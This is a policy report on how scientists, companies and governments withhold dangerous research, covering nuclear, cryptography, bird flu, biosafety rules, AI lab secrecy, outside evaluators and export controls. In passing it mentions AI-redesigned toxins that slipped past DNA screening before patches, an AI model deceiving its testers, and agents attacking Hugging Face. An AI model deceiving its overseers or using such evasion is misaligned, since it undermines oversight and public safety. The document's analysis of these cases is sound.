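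Cryptography also offers a rare chance to measure how long it takes others to rediscover a secret result. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had the idea of public-key cryptography by 1970 and found a method much like the MIT one in 1973, but they kept both secret until 1997. Academics with no access to their work published the idea six years after GCHQ had it, and the method within about four years of GCHQ finding it. Secrecy therefore gave Britain a lead of a few years, and it made little use of the discovery in that time.

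### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government but cannot forbid publication, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the mutations or the detailed methods.

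At the end of March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The new drafts made the danger look smaller, since Fouchier explained in his that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Health officials also wanted to know the mutations so they could look for them in wild birds, and the US government had found no workable way to give the details only to people who needed them. The Dutch government still made Fouchier apply for an export licence, over his protest. Both papers had appeared in full by late June.

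The dispute delayed publication by about half a year. The board made its first decision after the groups had finished their experiments, written up the results and talked about them at conferences, so the only choice left was how much to print. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which stopped work before there were new results to withhold. They extended it until January 2013. Laboratories kept to the pause, but it was easy to monitor because few of them had the equipment and containment to do the work.

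### American rules on risky biology since 2012

US policy also shifted its focus from papers to experiments. A March 2012 policy told agencies to review certain experiments on 15 dangerous agents and toxins, and a 2014 policy gave research institutions similar duties. From October 2014 to December 2017, the government paused funding for some work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It then replaced the pause with case-by-case review, and merged its rules in 2024. An executive order suspended funding again in May 2025.

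In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced the earlier rules with its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Federal money may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research". The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts, and bans work that is likely to produce any of them and could also seriously harm society. A researcher who thinks a project might come close to what is banned must have her institution assess it. If an agency is considering funding the project, an independent body reviews it, within 90 days where practicable, and makes a recommendation, but the agency decides. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

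The policy has few rules about publishing. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks for them, and editors "could consider" stricter review. The policy does not cover purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor AI in biology instead. An American scientist can therefore use federal money to design an agent on a computer, even if she could not use that money to build it, and the policy does not forbid her to publish the design.

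The rules are not yet fully in force. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November 2026, while another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still showed no guidance from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, and listed suspended projects as still paused. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that Congress would have to pass a law before the ban could cover all privately funded work.

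Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over new US rules for high-risk pathogen research, gives some idea of how much research such rules can halt. The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, thought it was meant to frighten people away from infectious-disease research in general. The rules' benefits are harder to measure than the research they halted, because nobody can count the accidents they may have prevented.

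### Details for vetted readers

In October 2025 *Science* tried publishing a paper while restricting access to its sensitive details, which the American government had been unable to arrange in 2012. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft or at companies that make or screen DNA, had tested the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders by comparing them with known toxins and pathogens. The team used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants that had different sequences but might still work. The software missed many of them. The team told the software's makers privately and helped them write patches, after which the programs caught about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

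Anyone can read the paper's account of the weakness and the fix, but IBBIS, an independent biosecurity organisation in Geneva, holds the sequences and some of the code. Applicants have to show who they are, where they work and why they need the material, and the more hazardous parts have stricter conditions. Szilard's 1939 plan and Breit's committee also shared sensitive results with selected readers, but they relied on physicists knowing each other, whereas IBBIS has to assess people it doesn't know.

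This arrangement suits a result that can be split according to who needs each part. Suppliers need the patch, most scientists need only the conclusion, and few people have a good reason to want the sequences. The bird flu papers were harder to split because health officials needed to know the mutations, which were also the dangerous part. It is also too early to know whether approved readers will keep the files to themselves. Even if they do, another group could generate similar variants, since the design tools are public. An attacker would still have to obtain the DNA, which is becoming harder. According to Harvard Medical School, from July 2027 researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that comply with a national screening policy.

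### The cases compared

| Case | Groups involved | Physical bottleneck | Who decided | How long it held | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two with the key result, several others asked to help | Uranium and, later, huge plants | The physicists, each group for itself | About three weeks | Little |
| Fission, from 1940 | Most American fission laboratories | The same | Breit's committee, then the government | About five years in print, less against spies | Delayed credit, and a clue for Flyorov |
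| Cryptography, from 1981 | A few dozen researchers | None | Authors, after advice from the NSA | Some years, with no clear end | Small delays and lasting distrust |
| Bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012 | Two | Virus samples, animals and secure laboratories | Journals, after advice from a government board | About three months before the board reversed itself | Papers delayed by about half a year |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 to 2013 | 39 scientists who signed | The same | The researchers | One year | A year of flu research |
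| US funding limits, since 2025 | All federally funded institutions | Laboratories, and the money itself | The government | Still in force | 40 projects suspended in 2025 |
| AI-designed proteins, since 2025 | One team from several organisations | Made-to-order DNA and laboratory skill | The authors, *Science* and IBBIS | Still in force | Other scientists must apply to check the data |

Restrictions on research held best during wartime or when someone also controlled something physical that the work required. Both conditions applied to wartime fission research. A shared fear of Germany persuaded people who disliked secrecy to accept it, and a reader who learned the method still needed uranium and a factory. Having few researchers in the field helped but was not enough, since two groups could not agree in 1939 to withhold their results.

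### Famous cases and AI

These cases are a poor sample because people who write about withholding research choose them for being dramatic and well documented. Secrecy that worked may have left nothing for historians to find. If GCHQ had not disclosed its work in 1997, we would think nobody had ever withheld public-key cryptography. Minor cases also get overlooked. In 2013, scientists in California withheld the gene sequence of what they thought was a new botulinum toxin until doctors had a treatment. Existing antitoxin turned out to work, and the sequence is now public. Withholding it did little harm, but it made it harder for others to check the claim that the toxin was new.

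Of these cases, only the voluntary cryptography scheme has a known objection rate, because the NSA counted every paper it reviewed. It objected to two of about 46, or roughly 4 percent, so dangerous papers may be less common than the famous cases suggest. The rate may not apply elsewhere, and authors who expected an objection could choose not to submit their papers.

Of the three fields, cryptography is the most like AI, because its results are also mathematics and code that companies want to use. But Wallerstein warned in 1982 that the NSA's review scheme might not suit other fields. The NSA understood the papers at least as well as their authors did, and it had very few to read. A single large AI conference now accepts more than 5,000 papers a year, over 50 times as many as the whole field of cryptography produced then. AI would need many more reviewers, and they would have to judge methods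 with far more varied uses than a cipher.

The nuclear case applies best to the largest AI models, which need data centres that outsiders can see and governments can control, and poorly to a small program that runs on a laptop. A mistake like the German one over carbon would also be less likely to last in AI. Bothe needed a rare sphere of very pure graphite and had no easy way to check his answer, whereas an engineer who doubts a training method can usually try it on a small model within days. But some methods work only at a large scale, so a rival without enough chips might abandon one of these too early.

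An analyst would find Flyorov's inference harder to repeat today. He could infer something from American physicists' silence because they normally published everything. The leading AI companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so an outsider can infer very little from one more missing paper. An outsider could learn more if a university group that had always published suddenly stopped, especially if its members had not gone to work for a company.

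## Surveys and observed practice in AI publication

A voluntary review scheme like the NSA's would need the cooperation of thousands of AI researchers. The main evidence of what they think is a survey conducted in autumn 2019 and published in 2021. The survey team wrote to about 3,000 people who had presented work at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 524 of them (about 17 percent) answered.

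### What researchers say they want

About 59 percent of respondents agreed that institutions doing machine-learning research should review it for potential harms before publishing it. Most also thought that authors should always describe their methods, although far fewer thought that they should always release the trained model. These views are compatible if one expects nearly every paper to pass review, as nearly every cryptography paper did. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers would tolerate a review than that they would accept being told not to publish.

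The response rate was low, and people who care about AI governance are probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, so true support for review may well be below 59 percent. If only 40 percent of the people who did not reply supported it, support among everyone invited would be about 43 percent.

Support would probably depend on who did the reviewing. Respondents highly trusted scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries. A scientific society would therefore start with more trust than a defence ministry. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to work on military logistics software.

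Later surveys have mostly asked different people or different questions. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Among the respondents, 98 percent agreed that companies trying to build AGI should review research internally before publishing it. This figure is less significant because the team had chosen people who knew about AGI safety and governance, and they agreed with almost everything. Across all 50 proposed practices, only 4.5 percent of their ratings expressed disagreement. Requiring companies to notify other laboratories received the lowest score, 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2.

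A team at University College London surveyed far more people, over 4,000 according to Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Its report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), covers researchers' values, their hopes for AI and the public's role in it. Another survey, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), is about how conferences judge papers. About 70 percent of its respondents believed that publishing rejected manuscripts with their authors' names could deter people from submitting poor AI-generated work. These researchers saw openness as a way to improve quality, and a rule that kept more papers from public view would work against that.

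### The staged release of GPT-2

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues recommended that researchers in especially risky areas assess the dangers of a result before publishing it, and use the assessment to decide how much to release. OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-2. In February 2019 it published a paper describing the model, but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. In the meantime, OpenAI gave some outside research groups early access and looked for signs of misuse.

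OpenAI reported the results with the final release. In tests by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the largest model's articles a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the next largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the largest model's text about 95 percent of the time, a rate the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

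The lack of misuse does not show that delaying GPT-2's release prevented any. Propagandists may have found the model too clumsy, or found it cheap enough to hire people instead.

The delay was also shorter in practice than OpenAI intended. In August, two recent Brown University graduates released their own version of the largest model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They mainly needed computing power, because OpenAI had published the method in February and kept back only the weights. OpenAI continued to withhold its model for more than two months after anyone could download this close copy. Giving outside groups early access was more useful than the delay, because they could study the model's risks before everybody had it.

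### Impact statements and six recommendations

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require each paper to include a statement about the broader impact of the work, good and bad. The organisers rejected only a handful of that year's more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. In 2021 the conference replaced the statement with questions in a checklist. Authors wrote the statements after they had finished the research, and they had little reason to dwell on the harm it might do because their readers were the reviewers deciding whether to accept the paper.

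The Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, asked whether researchers were even the right people to predict such harms, since few have any training in risk assessment. It also wondered whether publishing a list of possible harms would give somebody ideas. In 2021 it made six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Researchers should disclose more about their work in their papers, and make it normal to discuss its possible consequences.
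- Research leaders should consider those consequences earlier in a project, and commend people who identify bad ones.
- Conferences and journals should take account of consequences in peer review, and set up a separate process for papers that may be risky.

None of these would require anyone to withhold a result. The Partnership also described several ways to withhold part of one, for authors who wanted to. They could release it in stages, as OpenAI did, on a date announced in advance so that others could prepare, or after a particular event, such as another group coming close to the same result. They could also share the material only with people who applied for it. The Partnership expected these methods to delay misuse and reduce the number of people capable of it, but not to prevent it permanently.

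If each group acted alone, a competitor might launch a similar system while the cautious group was still working on safeguards. A conference that required public data might reject a paper because its authors had withheld theirs. A student might reconstruct the dangerous part of the research from what was published, and a young researcher might prefer an employer with no review process because she could publish everything there. It is also harder to know whom to warn than with a software flaw, because nobody is responsible for fixing people's tendency to believe realistic fake videos.

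The Partnership on AI also shared Whittlestone and Ovadya's worry that companies might pass off commercial secrecy as social responsibility.

### Companies publish less

In 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its network layout, and the amount and mixture of its training data. The company's March 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted all of these, along with the hardware, computing power and training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told a reporter that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition but would become more important. OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing the model.

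In February 2023, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company would now share papers only after turning the work into products, as journalists reported that May.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in late 2025. Some of the fall is due to new questions and a different set of companies, so it probably overstates how much disclosure declined. The index measures what companies say about their products and does not count unpublished papers.

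The evidence on unpublished papers comes mainly from staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, citing seven current and former scientists. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), they described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that DeepMind had begun waiting six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. A former employee quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* said DeepMind had come to care more about products than about sharing results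 for the public good. All these accounts repeat one newspaper report based on anonymous sources, so the exact rules are uncertain.

This kind of embargo had a precedent if Cottier is right that DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for nine months. Six months is longer than many of the lags between open and closed models that analysts measured in 2026, so rivals may have found something equivalent by the time an embargoed paper appears.

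DeepMind's priorities have changed as well. It won much of its scientific reputation with AlphaFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins that more than two million researchers have used. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* found that the company had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors to other work within a year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

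Outsiders learn about unpublished work partly from people who leave, and contracts can discourage them from talking. In October 2026 two former DeepMind employees in Britain revealed that their contracts banned them for life from criticising the company. After protests, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google also removed the lifetime ban from new contracts but left existing ones unchanged (IBTimes UK, *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*). British law overrides such clauses when workers report crimes or dangers to health and safety, but employees who aren't sure the law covers them may still keep quiet.

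Interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked AI researchers what companies would do with models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Some thought commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting would spread the capabilities beyond the companies anyway. Others expected companies to sell a weaker version and use the full one themselves.

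### Caution or commercial advantage

A company that fears misuse and one that fears its competitors will often withhold the same training method, so more secrecy is not evidence that safety norms are working. Which results a company withholds, and when it releases them, would be better evidence. A company that fears misuse would withhold mainly results that could help attackers, and would publish them once defenders were ready. It might also share them privately with regulators, or even with rivals who faced the same danger.

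DeepMind's reported embargo looks mostly commercial by this standard. It covers strategic papers even if they aren't dangerous, and it lasts six months regardless of whether anybody has built a defence. Researchers also said that the company had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Publishing that work would have embarrassed Google but hardly helped an attacker. The same researchers said that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The motive there is less clear, because attackers could exploit such weaknesses, but a company worried only about attackers could have warned OpenAI and published after a fix.

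Mixed motives aren't necessarily a problem, because a company that profits from being careful is more likely to stay careful. But its restraint may end when caution starts to cost money, so the most informative cases are those where a company gives up sales.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to approved users because of its skill at attacking software. OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research. Both companies turned away customers who would have paid, which is better evidence of caution than an unpublished training method. But there may also be commercial reasons for such limits. A company may lack the computing power to serve everyone, and rivals cannot easily train on the answers of a model they are not allowed to use.

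Anthropic also told the public a good deal about what Mythos Preview could do. This warned software makers outside the approved group, but it also informed rival developers. The restriction may still have been worthwhile because it gave Mozilla and others time to repair their software, though only about five months, until GLM-5.3.

### OpenAI's mathematics

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize, produced by a model that only OpenAI could use. The company says it set the model to work on such problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. In a dispute that had little to do with misuse, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, protested in an open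 letter that the companies' race threatened the purpose of their subject.

OpenAI then helped set up an independent group of mathematicians to advise on releasing such results. The group wanted companies to publish the prompts they gave their AI agents and the agents' reasoning. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, a Czech report on mathematicians' protests, recounts that the group also said on 29 September that it did not endorse testing closed models on advanced mathematics. A week later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It summarised how the model had reached ten of the results, but Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that the company withheld the prompts and the model's name.

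Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice, but the company had plainly not followed the main part. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics called the release of so many files at once "a demonstration of power". A mathematician who spent one week on each manuscript would need about 14 years to check them all. Computers had checked only about 300 of the results, and OpenAI soon retracted or corrected several papers. Publishing more than readers can check can leave them almost as dependent on the company as secrecy would.

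On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results but published only two: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn around in, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how fast computers can solve certain problems. It held back a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

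Fear of misuse does not explain that choice, since the disproof has more obvious practical consequences than the withheld proof. It reopens questions about how quickly computers could do tasks in biology and database management. The proof matters little to many physicists, who already assume that the theory is sound.

A better scholarly reason for the delay is that five physicists might catch a mismatch between a paper and its computer-checked proof before anyone else wastes time on it. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the computer-checked version of the Navier-Stokes proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the checked version probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. However, OpenAI announced the Yang-Mills result first, so it gets publicity for a claim that outsiders cannot check. The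 physicists' 1939 plan would have protected authors' credit by recording a paper's date, without any announcement.

The dispute may also make university researchers more secretive. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier-Stokes themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. Buckmaster says some mathematicians now fear they helped the model by using AI tools in their own research. He thinks they may become less willing to use the best tools or discuss unfinished work in public.

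### What outside evaluators may publish

When companies publish less, independent evaluators working inside them could tell the public about the risks without revealing the methods. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

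The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, which may make staff less candid when evaluators interview them. They also discussed barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. This would make it harder to compare companies, although a larger evaluation firm could send a different team to each.

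Trade secrets and evidence of risk are often the same information. For example, an evaluator might find that a model learned to deceive its testers because of a particular training step. Other developers need to know about the step to avoid the problem, but it may also be part of what makes the model good. If the company removes it from the report, readers will learn that the model deceives testers but not whether other companies' models are likely to do the same.

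By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval of whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it has made major redactions. This is a useful safeguard because readers who know about a gap can ask what is missing. But some existing contracts let a company block publication of anything confidential, and the company strongly influences what counts as confidential.

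OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an important report on its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and removed non-public information, while the report was being prepared, according to RBC-Ukraine, a news site summarising the Reuters story. The researchers said the edits left their main conclusions intact. Tone and emphasis still matter, because most people will read only the opening of a long technical report.

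A company that pays its evaluator may influence the report before anyone edits it. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture's evaluators are to have about the same access as an employee, far more than outsiders usually get. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with significant commercial ties to a laboratory should do this job. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profit groups that would use their own funds.

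Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators may learn less, even if they are free to publish whatever they find.

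## What export law already restricts, and what it leaves open

Companies and universities mostly decide for themselves what to withhold, but governments can compel them through export law, which covers knowledge as well as goods. Emailing a design to another country can count as an export. In the United States, explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same building can also count as one. But American law exempts most published research. The controls China proposed in October 2026 for its most advanced AI would also exempt anything already public.

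### The American exemption for research

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that open research accounted for very little of the technology the Soviets acquired. In September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which still underlies American policy. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Proprietary research and industrial design fall outside the definition because companies and governments ordinarily restrict the results.

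Under NSDD-189, agencies must leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires an agency to control research it funds, it should classify the work, preferably before awarding the grant. If the research is unclassified, the agency may not limit how scientists conduct or report it unless a statute allows it to. The directive binds agencies but not Congress, and any president could replace it.

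The Commerce Department's export regulations, which cover most dual-use technology, exempt information already published in a journal, at an open conference or on a public website. They also exempt the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, so a team can discuss its findings with foreign colleagues before the paper appears.

If the drone group from the first section worked at an American university, it would keep the exemption even if a company paid for the research and could check drafts for its own trade secrets. It would lose the exemption if it let the company forbid publication. Any controlled design documents that a camera maker lent the group would stay controlled, because the exemption covers only the group's own results. The group might also need a licence to send the drone itself abroad.

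The exemption therefore depends on whether researchers intend to publish, however dangerous the result is. A company that keeps a method secret because it could help attackers brings it under the regulations, even though a university team can publish the same method. This makes little practical difference for most AI methods, because the American control list does not list them. A company can generally send an unlisted method abroad without a licence unless it is destined for an embargoed country, a blacklisted organisation or a prohibited military use.

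### Foreign colleagues

If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The release can happen in a conversation or on a laboratory tour that reveals how a machine works. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or refugees. For everyone else, the Commerce Department looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a British citizen who once worked for a Chinese military university would count as British. Officials who vet academics look instead for links to a foreign army.

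In the best-known export prosecution of a professor, a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, in 2008 under the stricter rules for military technology. He received a four-year prison sentence. Roth had worked on a US Air Force project to control drones in flight with plasma devices instead of moving flaps. He gave a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data, and took project documents on a trip to China. He could not rely on the exemption for fundamental research because his contract carried export restrictions and the university's export officer had warned him.

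Deemed export rules would become a serious problem for AI companies if the government put training methods on the control list. Many of their researchers are foreign nationals, and a company might need a licence before some of them could read its code. This requirement could slow leaks, but it would also give those researchers a reason to work in another country and take their tacit knowledge with them.

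### Bernstein's program

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the method. The State Department told him he needed a licence, because the law then classed encryption software as a munition. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge held that source code is speech, since programmers read it and use it to explain ideas to each other. In May 1999 two of three appeal judges found that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds and had no firm deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

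The appeals court withdrew this decision that autumn so that more judges could rehear the case, although people often cite it as if it settled the matter. In January 2000 the government changed its rules to let anyone post encryption source code publicly after notifying officials, and a judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. In a separate case in 2000, another appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects source code, but it sent that case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

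A paper on a training method should be at least as well protected as Snuffle, because it is ordinary prose and equations. Model weights are a harder case. Researchers study them to find out how a model works, but nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation, and most people who download weights just want to run the model. The deemed export rules already make a similar distinction, covering source code but not object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people can hardly read. A court might well decide that weights are more like object code.

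### The short-lived control on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration put model weights on the American control list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It excluded open weights because they counted as published. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* describes an earlier draft from 10 December, in which officials argued that models of this size would make it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The draft put few limits on countries such as Britain and Japan and kept the weights from China and Russia.

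The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of it. So nobody found out whether the threshold was set at the right level, or how officials would have detected someone copying model weights to a server abroad.

The government has since acted against a single company without issuing a general rule. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to newer models, including Fable 5. Such an order is quicker to issue than a regulation, but it gives other developers little idea of which abilities would bring them a similar order.

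### Brain interfaces and robots

A 2018 law requires the Commerce Department to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. That November the department published a list of candidates, including several kinds of AI, brain-computer interfaces, swarming drones and self-assembling robots. The first AI control, in January 2020, covered only one narrow type of program for analysing satellite and aerial images.

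In October 2021 the department asked for comments on controlling brain-computer interfaces. Before controlling a technology, officials must consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect US research, and whether the control would stop the technology from spreading. Comments closed that December, and the department does not appear to have issued a control on the interfaces since. A control would be difficult to write because it would have to cover a soldier's headset but not a patient's implant, and engineers train the decoders for both in much the same way. The two experts who sorted papers for CSET had to read each one to separate enhancement from treatment.

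The American list has an entry for robots, but it covers unusual machines, such as those built to handle explosives, survive strong radiation or work above 30,000 metres. A walking robot like Mini Cheetah would fall outside it. Separate entries cover drones, mostly according to how long or how far they can fly. Published designs for any of these machines would normally be exempt.

China is adding more robots and drones to its controls. New or revised drone controls have applied since 18 November, and rules on legged robots take effect on 29 December 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). These controls belong to China's dual-use system, which is separate from its catalogue of controlled technologies. A robot sold with an AI model inside can fall under both. The catalogue may cover the model while the dual-use list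 covers the sensors, according to Mondaq's guide for Chinese manufacturers, *AI出海与出口管制*. Lawyers disagree about whether each later software update is another export.

The Chinese dual-use law also has something like a deemed export rule. It covers Chinese citizens and organisations that supply controlled items to foreigners, and it counts technical data as part of an item. On a plain reading, a professor in Beijing who gave a foreign student a controlled drone design would be exporting it.

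### China's Announcement 48

According to CSET, which has translated China's technology catalogue, it bans the export of some technologies and requires exporters to get permission for others. In 2020, while the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok, the Chinese government added the personalised recommendation methods used by such apps to the catalogue.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries would ban the export of 14 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI additions.

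The AI bans cover tools that generate malicious code and adapt it to avoid detection, if they could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance AI agents for such sensitive settings. Technologies that would need a licence include AI that finds software flaws, translation software for Chinese and minority languages, the design of certain AI and memory chips, and ways of linking more than 10,000 AI processors. One of the biomedical bans covers techniques for making pathogens more dangerous. The United States withdrew federal money for this kind of work in July.

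For the most advanced AI models, the draft would control much more than the finished weights. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, it would also cover the saved states of a model during training, the source code, the architecture, and methods for making training and operation more efficient. RAND's study of American laboratories calls roughly the same set of things algorithmic insights. Many Chinese companies release weights but not their training code and data, so the draft would protect knowledge they already keep secret.

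### Already public, or about to be

China's draft export catalogue would exempt technology that has entered the public domain through an academic paper or an open release. In answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry says that new open releases of AI technology would get automatic licences, more or less on filing. Akin reports that the exemption for public material applies to all the AI entries, but that automatic licences apply only to technologies on the restricted list. A company could therefore apply to release a powerful general model, but not a banned tool for writing malicious code.

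The exemption in the Chinese draft refers to technology that is already public, so it is narrower than the American one, which also protects unpublished results that scientists intend to publish. The ministry lists open releases, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards among the cases that would get automatic licences, but it does not mention the first publication of a paper. If an engineer in Hangzhou writes a paper on a secret method for training a controlled model, anyone can use it freely once it is published. It is much less clear whether she needs a licence to send the manuscript to a foreign journal, and the final rules would need to settle this.

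Foreigners could also keep using controlled models online. The ministry says no licence would be needed for access through an app, a website or an API (the interface through which one program uses another), or for lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device. Installing the full model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export. A Chinese company that installed it on its own cloud abroad could get an automatic licence. Online access would let rivals use distillation on Chinese models, as American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing with American ones.

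### "Important data" is a separate condition

Press accounts disagree about which models would need a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the draft would restrict models that were trained on "important data" and have at least two trillion parameters, or that rank in the global top ten. Shivam, citing the *South China Morning Post*, treats training on such data and meeting the technical thresholds as separate grounds for restriction.

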